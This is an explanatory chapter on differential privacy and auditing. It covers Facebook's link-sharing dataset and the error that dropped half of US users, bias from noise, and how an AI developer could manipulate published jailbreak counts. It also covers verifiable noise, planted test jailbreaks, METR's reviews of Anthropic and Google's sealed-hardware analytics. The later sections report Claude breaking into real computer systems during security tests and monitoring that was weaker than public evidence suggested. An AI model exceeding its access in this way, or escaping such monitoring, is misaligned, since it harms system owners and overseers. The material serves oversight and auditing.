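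## Facebook's link-sharing data and the error behind the noise

Facebook also had to protect people with many records when, in 2020, it gave outside researchers a differentially private table of how its users viewed and shared web links. The researchers wanted to study Facebook's effect on elections and the spread of misinformation, so they relied on the company they were studying to supply the data and add the noise. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the table left out about half of its US users.

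### Two years of negotiation

The project began in April 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Two academics, Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, founded Social Science One to negotiate with Facebook and select research projects. They expected the release to take about two months, but it took almost two years.

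Privacy was a major cause of the delay. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), by Kifer, Messing and colleagues, most of them paid advisers to Facebook, describes how the plans changed. Facebook first intended to use k-anonymity, which hides each person in a group of at least k people with the same recorded characteristics. Privacy researchers objected that this gave no substantive guarantee, and the partners switched to differential privacy. Social Science One wrote in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that it had agreed to this to comply with "Facebook's interpretation of the applicable privacy laws". Facebook, the company under study, therefore had considerable influence over what researchers could see.

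Facebook had also wanted to let researchers run their own queries on the underlying records through a system that added noise to each answer. Existing software could not handle so much data or so many records per person, so Facebook released a finished table as a stopgap. Facebook (2020) reported contributing more than $11 million and 20 full-time staff over two years. It also promised that researchers could publish their findings without its approval.

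### What the table contained

The first full version of the dataset went live on 17 January 2020, according to *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release* (Messing, 2020). The *URL Shares FAQ* from Meta, Facebook's parent company, gives its size as 37,983,353 links and about 635 billion rows. Each row counts the users of one age group and gender, in one country and month, who viewed, clicked, shared or liked a link, or reacted to it in another way. For the United States, Facebook also split the counts by "political page affinity", a score from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative) that it estimated from the pages people followed.

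The privacy unit is a single action, such as Alice sharing a particular link. Kifer and colleagues call this a "principled compromise", because protecting whole users would have been better. Facebook made the noise large enough that the guarantees for single actions would add up to a reasonable guarantee for nearly everyone, rather than capping each user's contributions. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, on the blog Ted is writing things, gives ε = 0.41 for each type of action for 99% of users, and ε = 1.69 across all types for 96.6% of users, both with δ = 10⁻⁵. These values exclude the privacy budget Facebook spent on choosing the links and finding out how active the top 1% of users were.

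The noise is Gaussian. *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (Karrer, Kifer and colleagues, 2022) gives codebook figures of 2,228 for its standard deviation on views and 0.349 for the more exact ε. With that much noise, someone who had viewed about 51,600 links would have this ε, and someone with four times as many views would have ε ≈ 0.74. Because each user's activity is not capped, the totals include everything the heaviest users did, but those users get a weaker privacy guarantee.

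An error of thousands of views makes the row for most links almost useless, but it hardly matters for large totals. In Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner's *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs* (2021), the 95% interval for views of Fox News links runs from 22.2 to 22.3 billion. For Infowars, a conspiracy site, it runs from 338 to 377 million. For 130 links that fact-checkers had rated false, all from a much smaller site, it runs from 556,000 to 2 million.

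### How noise biases a regression

Noise that averages out to zero in a total can still bias other statistics. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, warn that such noise can make a relationship between variables look weaker or stronger than it is, or even reverse its apparent direction.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many more shares a link gets for each additional like. Meta's *Statistical modeling using svinfer*, a tutorial for users of the table, uses this example and gives the noise on likes a standard deviation of 22, or a variance of 484. Suppose that the true slope is 0.3, so ten more likes go with three more shares, and that the true numbers of likes have a variance of 400. The noise raises the variance of the published likes to 884. It does not change how likes and shares vary together, because it is independent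 of both. An ordinary regression therefore gives a slope of

0.3 × 400/884 ≈ 0.14,

less than half the true value. More data would not help, since the estimate would only settle more firmly on 0.14.

The correction is simple if the publisher discloses the variance of the noise, s². For one explanatory variable, the researcher calculates

corrected slope = covariance of likes and shares / (variance of published likes − s²).

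Here the corrected slope is 120/(884 − 484) = 0.3. The correction widens the margin of error, especially when most of the variation is noise. If the true variance were only 100, the published variance would be 584, and a 5% sampling error in that figure would move the corrected slope to about 0.23 or 0.42. Noise on the shares also widens the margin, but it doesn't bias the slope.

With two explanatory variables, noise can change the sign of a coefficient. Suppose likes raise shares by 1 and comments lower them by 0.3, with both variables scaled to a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If only the likes have noise, also with a variance of 1, an ordinary regression gives 0.26 for likes and +0.29 for comments. Posts with many comments also tend to have many likes, so the regression attributes part of the effect of likes to comments.

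Evans and King released their correction as software for the programming language R. Facebook produced a Python version, svinfer, which could not handle squares, logarithms or ratios of noisy variables. A companion paper, *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases, II* (Evans and King, 2020), extends the method to proportions and weighted averages.

Researchers also had to avoid summing more noisy rows than necessary. The table has to include empty rows, so a link has rows for later months even if nobody used it any more. A link's total likes over 31 months, seven age groups and three genders is the sum of 651 noisy numbers, and its error has a standard deviation of about 560. For the first month alone, the total is the sum of 21 numbers, and the standard deviation is about 100. Meta advises researchers to drop the later months, since people mostly engage with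 a link within a month of its first appearance.

### Half of the US users were missing

On 10 September 2021 Facebook told the researchers that the US data excluded everyone without a detectable political leaning. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reported that the data covered only about half of US users, those who had engaged with political pages enough for Facebook to estimate their views. Facebook said that data from other countries appeared to be accurate. A processing step that discards records with an empty political score would have this effect, since the score exists only for US users.

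Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, found the problem when he noticed that the table did not match Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Report, a public summary of what people in the US see most in their feeds, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) reports that Facebook apologised by email and on a call with 47 people. If the error was there from the start, it had lasted almost 20 months.

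Bailey and colleagues had presented their paper two weeks earlier. They added a note that its results cover only the half of US users with a political score, whose behaviour may differ from everyone else's.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, measured how much the missing users changed one result. In a July 2021 research note, they had compared Facebook's table with data from the market research company Nielsen on a representative sample of people. They repeated the comparison after Facebook supplied the corrected figures.

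| Source, December 2018 | Fake news as a share of clicks on links |
|---|---|
| Nielsen, all links clicked on Facebook | 2.5% |
| Nielsen, only links that are in Facebook's table | 7% |
| Facebook's table, half of US users missing | 10% |
| Facebook's table, corrected | 7% |

The error made Facebook look worse than it was, because the missing users clicked on fake news much less often. If both halves clicked on the same number of links, fake news made up about 4% of the missing half's clicks.

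The table also shows a larger bias that Facebook's correction could not remove. A link entered the data only if people had shared it publicly about 100 times, and fake news that people see is more likely to pass this threshold than other links. The threshold alone raised the share from 2.5% to 7%. Removing small cells from a jailbreak table could distort percentages in the same way.

### Whether the noise hid the gap

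The noise was far too small to hide the loss of half the users. Bailey and colleagues' interval for Fox News is only about 0.2% either side of its midpoint. If the missing users saw these links as often as the others, the true number was about 44 billion instead of 22 billion. The interval correctly accounted for the noise but not for the missing users, just as a margin for privacy noise on a jailbreak count does not account for a faulty classifier's errors.

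Other features of the release made the gap harder to find. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) points out that the table omits the number of different users it covers, both in total and in each group. Many researchers asked for more descriptive statistics, but Meta replied that it could not provide them all without weakening the privacy guarantee. Meta also discouraged them from comparing the table with CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts, because the two covered different accounts. The advice was statistically sound, but it ruled out an obvious check. Since researchers could use the full table only on Facebook's servers, they couldn't easily keep an old version to compare with a new one.

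Facebook could have published the number of users with differential privacy. Even at ε = 0.01, the Laplace noise would have been only about ±300. A published total of 100 million for a service with 200 million US users would have exposed the problem at once.

The table's columns also contained a clue. The version that Bailey and colleagues used in May 2021 had a category for people of unknown age, but none of its five political groups was for people whose politics were unknown. The corrected data that Fraxanet and colleagues used has this sixth group. A missing category is easy to overlook, but anyone who had asked where those people were might have found the error without a second source.

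Noise may also make researchers less suspicious of odd figures. They had to get used to negative view counts, and to links with fewer shares than "shares without clicks". Noise explains both, but it cannot explain a large and consistent shortfall.

Comparisons with other data were more useful than any check within the table. In July 2021, weeks before Facebook's announcement, Allen and colleagues had estimated 10% from Facebook's table and 7% from the matching Nielsen data. But the gap had other possible explanations, such as differences between mobile and desktop use. Giglietto's comparison led to the discovery of the error because both sets of figures came from Facebook and described what US users saw. Such a comparison is good at catching honest mistakes, but a company that wanted to deceive could make its own reports agree.

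The privacy guarantee still held, because it limits how much any one action can change the published figures, and the missing users' actions did not change them at all. But correcting the table could use more of the privacy budget, as with OpenAI's revised figures for old months. If Facebook added fresh noise to the corrected counts, ε for views would rise from about 0.35 to 0.51 for someone with 51,600 views who was in both versions. A developer that publishes safety statistics should keep part of its privacy budget for corrections, or it may later have to choose between leaving an error in place and breaking its privacy promise.

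### Access since the error

Facebook supplied corrected data, and researchers kept using the table. Fraxanet and colleagues studied US news from 2017 to 2020 and found that low-quality sites received about 20% to 30% of clicks on popular news sites. The noise was too small to see in their graphs, partly because they left out less popular sites, where it would have mattered. The table has grown to 63.5 million links, according to the University of Maryland.

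Meta says approved researchers can download a smaller set of tables but can use a larger set only on its own platform. Outsiders therefore still depend on Meta if they want to repeat a study of the full data.

CrowdTangle showed public posts without added noise, but it also had gaps. Researchers at New York University discovered that posts from around the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol had disappeared from it, according to NYU Tandon's *Thousands of Jan. 6 posts disappear from Facebook's transparency tool*. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024 and replaced it with the Meta Content Library, which is open only to approved researchers. In the EU, vetted researchers can also request data under the Digital Services Act.

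A newer data set, Meta's *Engagement with Facebook Posts with Civic News URLs* (2023), includes some of the information that could have exposed the error. The data set, which a university archive distributes, covers US adults who use Facebook at least monthly. It reports audience size as well as the number of views.

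## When the curator is the company being audited

Facebook left out half of its US users by accident, but a developer that wanted better safety figures could leave users out on purpose. Differential privacy would not prevent this, because it limits only what readers can learn about individual users.

### Two threat models

A threat model describes who might cheat and what they want. The usual one for differential privacy trusts the curator, who holds the data, and guards against people who might use the published statistics to learn about individuals. An auditor's is almost the reverse, because the curator is the one who might misreport the statistics.

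| | Differential privacy | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cheat | The reader | The developer |
| Who follows the rules | The developer | The reader |
| What the cheat wants | To learn about one user | To make the product look safer |
| What the defence needs | Noise that the reader can't see | Evidence that the reader can check |

The two defences conflict. If the developer reveals the noise, anyone can subtract it and recover the exact count. If the developer keeps it secret, nobody outside can tell whether a low figure comes from the noise or from cheating. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2023) gives the example of a vote on pizza toppings, where whoever runs the server that counts the votes knows how some people will vote, drops their ballots and blames the noise for any discrepancy.

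A developer may want to report a high count of blocked jailbreaks, which can make its safeguards look effective, and a low count of successful ones, which make them look weak. The examples below assume that it wants a low count, but an auditor has to check whether counts are too high as well as too low.

### What the developer controls

The developer decides which logs to keep, which accounts to exclude and what counts as a case. It also sets the classifier's threshold, draws any sample, chooses ε, adds the noise and picks the publication date. The table shows how much each choice could change the invented service's monthly counts, which are 20,000 cases of the common jailbreak and 40 of the rare one. The noise scale is 20, based on a cap of 20, one category and ε = 1.

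| Choice | Example | Common type (20,000) | Rare type (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | One day in thirty is missing | −670 | −1 |
| Exclusions | Banned accounts, which made half of the attempts, don't count | −10,000 | −20 |
| Definition | Only successful attempts count, and one in ten succeeds | −18,000 | −36 |
| Classifier threshold | Recall falls from 90% to 60% | −6,000 | −12 |
| Sample | The developer draws 100 samples of 1% and keeps the lowest | −3,500 | −40 |
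| Noise | The developer draws the noise 100 times and keeps the lowest | −86 | −86 |
| ε | The developer chooses 0.01 instead of 1 | Margin grows from ±60 to ±6,000 | Margin grows from ±60 to ±6,000 |

The figure for the noise follows from the Laplace distribution. One draw falls more than t noise scales below zero with probability ½e^(−t), so the lowest of 100 draws does so with probability

1 − (1 − ½e^(−t))^100.

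This reaches 50% at t ≈ 4.3, which corresponds to a drop of 4.3 × 20 ≈ 86 in the count. The rare type's published count would typically be about −46, which the developer could round up to zero. The common type's count would fall by only 0.4%. Even a million redraws would lower the count by only about 270.

Redrawing also weakens users' privacy, because even the draws that the developer discards use up some of the privacy budget.

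Choosing among samples is far more effective, because at a 1% sampling rate the sampling error is much larger than the noise. It is also hard to detect, because privacy amplification requires the developer to keep the sample secret.

The classifier's threshold is the score above which it flags a conversation. Raising the threshold enough to cut recall from 90% to 60% hides about 70 times as many common jailbreaks as redrawing the noise does. It probably also removes many false positives, so the developer could truthfully announce a more precise classifier. If the developer kept correcting its count with the old recall of 90%, it would publish an estimate of about 13,300.

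A very low ε is harder to criticise because it gives users more privacy, but at ε = 0.01 the noise would hide a rise from 20,000 to 25,000 jailbreaks. The timing of reports can also hide misuse. If monthly counts vary between 15,000 and 25,000, a developer that reports one month a year can wait for a month with a low count.

### Proving that the noise is honest

Verifiable differential privacy removes the developer's control over the noise. The developer publishes the statistic with a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the procedure. The proof reveals nothing else about the data or the noise.

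The method of Biswas and Cormode relies on commitments. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: others can't see the number inside, and the person who sealed it can't change it later. To commit to a number x, the developer picks a random number r and publishes

Com(x, r) = g^x × h^r,

where g and h are public elements of a suitable mathematical group. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, so a verifier can add up numbers that it can't see.

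For a count of accounts that attempted a jailbreak, the protocol would work as follows:

1. **Commit to the data.** The developer publishes a commitment for each account, containing 1 if the account has a flagged conversation and 0 if not. It proves that each commitment contains 0 or 1, since otherwise it could hide a −5,000 among them.
2. **Choose private coins.** The developer picks a long list of zeros and ones, commits to each and again proves that each is 0 or 1.
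3. **Toss public coins.** For each private coin, the developer and the verifier each commit to a random number and then reveal it. The sum of the two numbers determines a public coin, which is fair if at least one of them chose honestly.
4. **Combine the coins.** Wherever the public coin is 1, the developer flips its private coin. The number of ones in the resulting list is the noise.
5. **Publish.** The developer publishes the true count plus the noise, together with a number that combines the random values from its commitments.
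6. **Check.** The verifier knows which coins the developer had to flip and can adjust the commitments accordingly. It multiplies all the commitments together and checks that the product matches the published numbers.

Suppose the true count is 412 and there are only four coins. The developer's private coins are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the public coins are 0, 1, 0, 0, so the combined coins are 1, 1, 0, 1. The developer publishes 412 + 3 = 415. Readers subtract 2, the average number of ones in four fair tosses, and get 413. The verifier knows the public coins but not the private ones, so it can't work out the noise.

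The developer can choose its private coins however it likes, but it has to commit to them before it knows which ones it will have to flip, so it can't choose the noise. It could still abandon a run with an unfavourable result and claim that its computer had crashed. The verifier would notice the abandoned run, so a regulator would need a rule for how many restarts to allow.

The developer could also rig the coins if the verifier helped it. Several organisations can take part in the tosses to reduce this risk, since one honest participant is enough to keep the coins fair.

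### The cost of the proof

For a count over a million records with 262,144 coins, the steps took about 19 seconds on an Apple M1 computer, excluding network communication. At the same speed, proving that 50 million account commitments each contain 0 or 1 would take about 20 minutes, and checking the proofs would take another 20, which is easily fast enough for a monthly release.

The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem. Biswas and Cormode give a formula for ε that a developer can solve for the number of coins:

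number of coins = 100 × ln(2/δ)/ε².

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the paper's formula gives about 1,450 coins. Their total has a standard deviation of 19, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise. This widens the margin from about ±3 to ±37, which matters little for the common jailbreak but makes the rare type's count of 40 nearly useless. A tighter analysis would probably allow much less noise, since Gaussian noise with the same guarantee has a standard deviation of about 4. The speed test uses 262,144 coins, whose total has a standard deviation of 256. The paper pairs that number of coins with ε = 0.88, which does not fit its formula.

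The proof also weakens the theoretical guarantee of differential privacy, which normally protects users even from a reader with unlimited computing power. Biswas and Cormode prove that a verifiable count cannot be secure against both a reader and a developer with unlimited computing power. If the verifier could be sure that secret noise was fair, the verifier and the developer could also toss a fair public coin by revealing the noise afterwards. But earlier research had shown that two parties with unlimited computing power cannot do this, because one of them can always raise the chance of its preferred result to almost 71%. The method therefore relies on the discrete logarithm problem being too hard to solve in practice. This is a reasonable assumption, since most online security depends on similar ones.

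*Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (Munilla Garrido, Babel and Sedlmeir, 2022) describes an earlier system for proving that the noise in individual survey answers was generated honestly. The interviewer sends a random challenge, the respondent signs it with a secret key, and the signature determines the noise. Any number of people can then check the same short proof without having to take part themselves.

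The program printed in the paper accepts any valid signature, but its signature scheme, EdDSA, allows many valid signatures for the same challenge, so a dishonest respondent could keep signing until the noise was favourable. A signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per challenge would prevent this.

### Missing logs and wrong labels

A verified count can still be wrong if the data behind it are wrong. Biswas and Cormode point out that in the single-curator version, the curator decides which records to include. If the developer never commits to the banned accounts, the proof correctly shows the total for everyone else. The proof therefore prevents a developer from hiding the 86 cases by redrawing the noise, but not from hiding the 10,000 with exclusions or the 6,000 with the classifier.

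Their definition of verifiability is stricter and treats any tampering with users' records as cheating. But it assumes users commit to their own records. A chatbot user's app could commit to the text of a conversation, but the jailbreak label comes from the developer's classifier. The developer would have to prove it ran the right classifier on the right text, which is much harder than proving a sum.

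Munilla Garrido and colleagues solve a similar problem by accepting only answers that a trusted authority has signed, such as an age on a digital identity card. No such authority certifies whether a conversation is a jailbreak.

Even a developer that tries to be thorough can overlook part of its logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from security tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, so a proof based on the original 141,000 would have confirmed the wrong total. Anthropic discovered the missed transcripts in August 2026 while assembling material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

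Classifiers can also fail for a long time without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### Test conversations planted by an auditor

An auditor can measure recall by having conversations whose correct labels it already knows. It opens ordinary-looking accounts, attempts known jailbreaks and later checks how many the developer counted. This way, nobody has to search the unflagged conversations for missed cases.

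The developer should commit to the labels for all accounts before the auditor reveals which ones are its test accounts. Otherwise, the developer could label those accounts with special care. After the reveal, the developer opens only the commitments for the test accounts.

A hundred planted jailbreaks can be enough to refute a claimed recall of 90%. If the classifier catches 60 of them, its recall on them is 60% ± 10 percentage points, clearly below the claim. The auditor can also detect missing logs, because it knows which conversations it planted. If 1% of conversations are missing from the logs and the auditor plants 300 at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of its own is missing. To find gaps like the one in Anthropic's search, the auditor would have to spread its tests across all plans, languages and days.

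The tests don't reduce real users' privacy, because the auditor reads only its own conversations. The auditor can subtract its test cases from the published count without using any of the privacy budget. But if the developer labels only a 1% sample of accounts, about 99% of the test accounts will have no label. The auditor would then need many more accounts, or the developer would have to run its classifier on the test accounts separately.

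Developers would probably object that the auditor is breaking their rules, may obtain dangerous answers and could leak working jailbreaks. A regulator could limit the tests to less harmful requests and give auditors legal permission. Making the tests realistic is harder, because an auditor's jailbreaks may be easier to catch than those of experienced abusers, and a dishonest developer might recognise test accounts by their payment details or writing style.

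### Relabelling in a secure room

Real abuse may look different from anything an auditor would invent, so the developer could let independent reviewers label real conversations in a secure room, on computers that prevent copying. The auditor and the developer should choose the conversations together, using the same kind of public coin tosses as in the proof, so that neither can pick convenient ones.

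Besides checking flagged conversations for false positives, the auditor can estimate recall by running its own classifier on the logs in the secure room. Reviewers then check a random sample of the conversations this classifier flags until they have confirmed 400 real jailbreaks. If the developer's classifier had flagged 240 of those, the recall of the developer's classifier is about 60% ± 5 percentage points. This assumes the two classifiers make independent mistakes, but in practice both will tend to miss the best-disguised jailbreaks, so the true recall is probably lower.

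Users lose much more privacy than with planted tests, because outsiders read at least 400 real conversations and may recognise somebody they know. Adding noise to the results can still protect users from people who read them, with little loss of accuracy. One conversation changes the recall estimate by 0.25 percentage points, so at ε = 1 the noise is about ±0.75 points.

A developer could object that it promised its users confidentiality, that its corporate contracts forbid outside access, and that outside reviewers would learn how to evade its classifier. The first two objections are serious, and the developer would have to settle them in its privacy policy and contracts before collecting the conversations. If the review excluded corporate accounts, the auditor could not check for abuse through them. The third objection applies to the developer's own reviewers too, and it already has to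 trust them.

### An outside curator

A developer could also hand the data to another organisation, which would draw the sample, add the noise and publish the statistics on a fixed date. If this curator received only the number of flagged conversations for each account, it would see no text but would have to trust the developer's logs and labels. If it received the full conversations, it could run its own classifier and apply its own definitions. But it would then hold a second copy of highly sensitive data, and the developer and its users would have good reason to object because hackers could steal that copy and courts could demand it.

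The multi-server version of Biswas and Cormode's method avoids the second copy for some counts. Each user's device splits its answer into random-looking pieces and sends one to each of two or more servers. If at least one server follows the rules, the others can't read the answer or leave it out. Each server has to add its own noise in case the others add none, which with two servers makes the standard deviation of the total noise about 1.4 times as large.

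This could work for the crisis referrals that California requires companies to count, because a user's device can detect when the chatbot displays a hotline number. The developer could not quietly drop a referral on its servers. But the developer also writes the app and could program it to under-report, so outsiders would have to inspect its code. The method helps much less with jailbreaks, because the device has no label showing whether a jailbreak occurred.

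### Exact figures for regulators

Two-tier access gives the public noisy figures and a regulator exact ones. The regulator can compare the two to detect manipulated noise without any cryptography. With a noise scale of 20, noise drawn once a month would usually average within 16 of zero over twelve months. If a developer instead redrew the noise 100 times every month and kept the lowest draw, its published counts would be about 86 too low on average.

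Exact figures can also show whether a small count is real, such as whether the 40 rare jailbreaks come from 20 countries or from one. But they still depend on the developer's logs and labels, so the regulator should also receive a list of exclusions, a history of changes to the classifier, and the results of planted tests.

This arrangement gives users no formal protection from the regulator's staff, who could use exact monthly tables for a differencing attack like the one on Maria. Giving staff only worldwide totals, without breakdowns by customer or day, would greatly reduce this risk. A developer may reasonably fear that leaks or public records requests will make the exact figures public, and may also object that the regulator could use them to impose fines. Enabling fines is partly the purpose of an audit, although fining companies for high counts would encourage them to detect less misuse.

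Even the regulator's verdict can leak information. Suppose the regulator announces each month whether the noise was within ±60. If the developer publishes 20,061 and the regulator approves the figure, the true count must be at least 20,001. Someone who knows that the count is 20,000 without Maria would learn that she was counted. It is safer for the regulator to report whether the developer followed the procedure, without disclosing the size of each month's noise.

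### What confidential access changed at Anthropic

Anthropic already gives METR confidential access to evidence about its models. The resulting reviews are about the models' dangers rather than counts of misuse, but they show what an outsider can learn from material the public doesn't see.

For METR's March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied five passages it had removed from the public version of the report, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. Laplace noise with a scale of 1 would have hidden an error of this size. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, but considered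 the evidence in the report inadequate.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the risk that Anthropic's models might act against people's wishes in high-stakes settings. It relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version convinced the reviewers that monitoring, one of Anthropic's safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

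Anthropic could have blocked that review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made minor changes after the company commented, but did not alter any conclusions. This disclosure is valuable because readers otherwise can't tell whether a company with veto power over a review suppressed anything in it.

A November review shows how a public figure can be accurate but misleading. Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below 2 and a higher value described as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A developer could likewise describe 19,970 jailbreaks as "fewer than 20,000",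 and an auditor would need the exact figure to put that description in context.

For this review, Anthropic shared extensive data beyond the private report. It could again remove confidential information, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the reviewers could disclose whether anything had been removed and whether their findings depended significantly on it. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An auditor of misuse counts would need the same right to disclose, so that readers would at least know when the public evidence doesn't support the auditor's conclusion.

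Anthropic has also widened METR's access. On 15 October, three weeks before the November review appeared, it announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

SE Gyges had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026) that such an arrangement would not be enough. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR's staff would meet the independence rules for accountants, and thinks METR has too few people and no powers that Anthropic can't take away.

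The reviews are evidence that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic, but the objection about METR's powers still stands. Giving up a veto makes it harder for Anthropic to suppress a finding, but Anthropic could still end METR's access. A law could give an auditor of misuse counts a right to see the logs, which the developer couldn't withdraw, and fund the audit through a levy on all developers. The auditor would still need enough staff to use that right, since six people can read only a tiny fraction of 481 million transcripts.

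## Google's sealed-hardware analytics

On 30 October 2025, Google announced Provably Private Insights, an attempt to use hardware for part of an auditor's job. A language model on Google's servers processes private text that Google's staff can't see, and the system releases only noisy totals. Outsiders can check how the system protects users without relying on Google's assurances, but they can't check the accuracy of the totals in the same way.

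The system runs in trusted execution environments, sealed hardware that hides data from the machine's operator and can prove to outsiders which program it runs. Google uses AMD server processors with a feature called SEV-SNP. According to Asad, McClurg and Woodhead's *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), this feature encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds, and detects tampering with that memory.

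### One recording's path to the total

Google uses the system in Recorder, an app for its Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech. The app's developers wanted to know whether people record reminders, business meetings or something else. The announcement, Lagzdin and Ramage's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (2025), and a white paper, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues' *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), describe what happens to a transcript:

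1. **Checking the server.** The phone downloads an encryption key from Google's key service, which itself runs in sealed hardware. It checks that the service is running the published program.
2. **Encrypting.** The phone encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it and the privacy settings they must use. Google can store the upload but can't read it.
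3. **Unlocking.** A program in another sealed machine asks for the decryption key. The key service releases it only if the program and its settings match the policy.
4. **Labelling.** Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, reads the transcript and picks a topic. The program then resets the model, so nothing carries over to the next transcript.
5. **Counting.** Several sealed machines cap what each upload can add and count the topics in parallel. Another machine merges their counts and adds noise.
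6. **Releasing.** The key service records that the uploads have contributed to a result, then unlocks the noisy totals for Google's analysts.

### How a phone checks the server

The phone relies on remote attestation, a report signed by the server's processor about the software the server is running. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) explains how Google builds this report. When the sealed machine starts, the processor computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the first piece of software it loads. This first piece, which is small enough for one expert to read in full, then computes the hash of the next piece, and so on up to the key service. The report also covers the service's encryption key, so the phone can verify that only this program can decrypt what it sends.

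People can't identify a program from its hash alone, so Google publishes the source code. Anyone can compile it and check that the result has the same hash. This shows which program is running, but people still have to read the code to find out whether it protects users.

Google could also show researchers a strict policy and send Maria's phone a lax one. To prevent this, phones accept only key-service programs and policies that appear in Rekor, a public log run by an independent non-profit. Entries in the log are permanent, so anyone can find every policy that a phone might accept.

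The log exposes a bad policy but doesn't block it. If Google signed and logged a policy with very little noise, phones could accept it, and users would depend on somebody noticing. Eichner and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which phones would also require an independent auditor's signature. Google's production system did not use this option as of the paper's March 2025 update.

### A privacy budget that the operator can't reset

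The key service records how often each pipeline has used the uploads, to stop an operator from rerunning a count and averaging out the noise. It stores this record in the same sealed memory as the decryption keys, so restarting the service to erase the record also destroys the keys.

This also prevents the operator from drawing the noise 100 times and publishing the lowest result. The operator can make the programs produce 100 encrypted results, but the key service will unlock only one, and the operator has to choose it without seeing the numbers. The noise needs no cryptographic proof as long as the hardware works as intended.

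Deletion is harder to enforce because sealed hardware has no trusted clock of its own. The key service erases old keys after a set time, so an operator that supplies the wrong time could keep data usable for longer than it promised.

### What Google has learned with it

Google first used the underlying technology in Gboard, its Android keyboard, to find words missing from the dictionary. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that the technology found 3,600 Indonesian words in two days. The previous method added noise on each phone, took weeks, and guaranteed only ε = 10 per device per day against a server with access to the uploads. The new method guarantees ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 per device per week.

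For Recorder, Google published an example chart of topics with ε = 1. Neither announcement gives δ, although an example policy from Eichner and colleagues limits it to 10⁻¹⁵. The Recorder data come only from some of the transcripts of users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting. Neither the announcement nor the white paper gives the rate at which Gemma picked the right topic.

Lagzdin and Ramage call the ε = 1 guarantee "user-level", but Cheu and colleagues write that the system treats each upload as a separate privacy unit. These descriptions agree only if each person contributes a single upload. Someone whose phone sent five transcripts separately would have ε = 5. Phones can cap their uploads at one per period, and Google plans to let its sealed programs group uploads by user and week. A chatbot developer would need this kind of grouping to protect its heaviest users.

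The system is also still small. Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, the slides for a June 2026 USENIX talk, reports that Google's production systems run only on ordinary processors and handle up to about 100,000 inputs per batch. Speed and memory become serious problems for models with more than 20 billion parameters, five times as many as Gemma 3 4B.

The invented chatbot service has 500 million conversations a month, so it would need 5,000 such batches. Suppose each account's conversations go into one batch, each account counts once, and every batch gets Laplace noise with a scale of 1. The monthly total would then have an error of about ±200 instead of ±3. An error of 200 is 1% of the common jailbreak's count but five times the rare one's. A larger system could avoid this by merging all the counts before adding noise.

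### Leaks from sealed hardware

The privacy guarantee depends on the hardware keeping its data secret. One danger is a side channel, an indirect clue such as how long a program takes or which parts of memory it uses. Eichner and colleagues warn that side channels could reveal the encryption keys or the noise. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) points out that sealed virtual machines leave this problem to the developers who use them, and that the available defences are often too slow or too specialised. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that monitoring memory use on sealed Intel hardware could reveal what users had typed to a language model.

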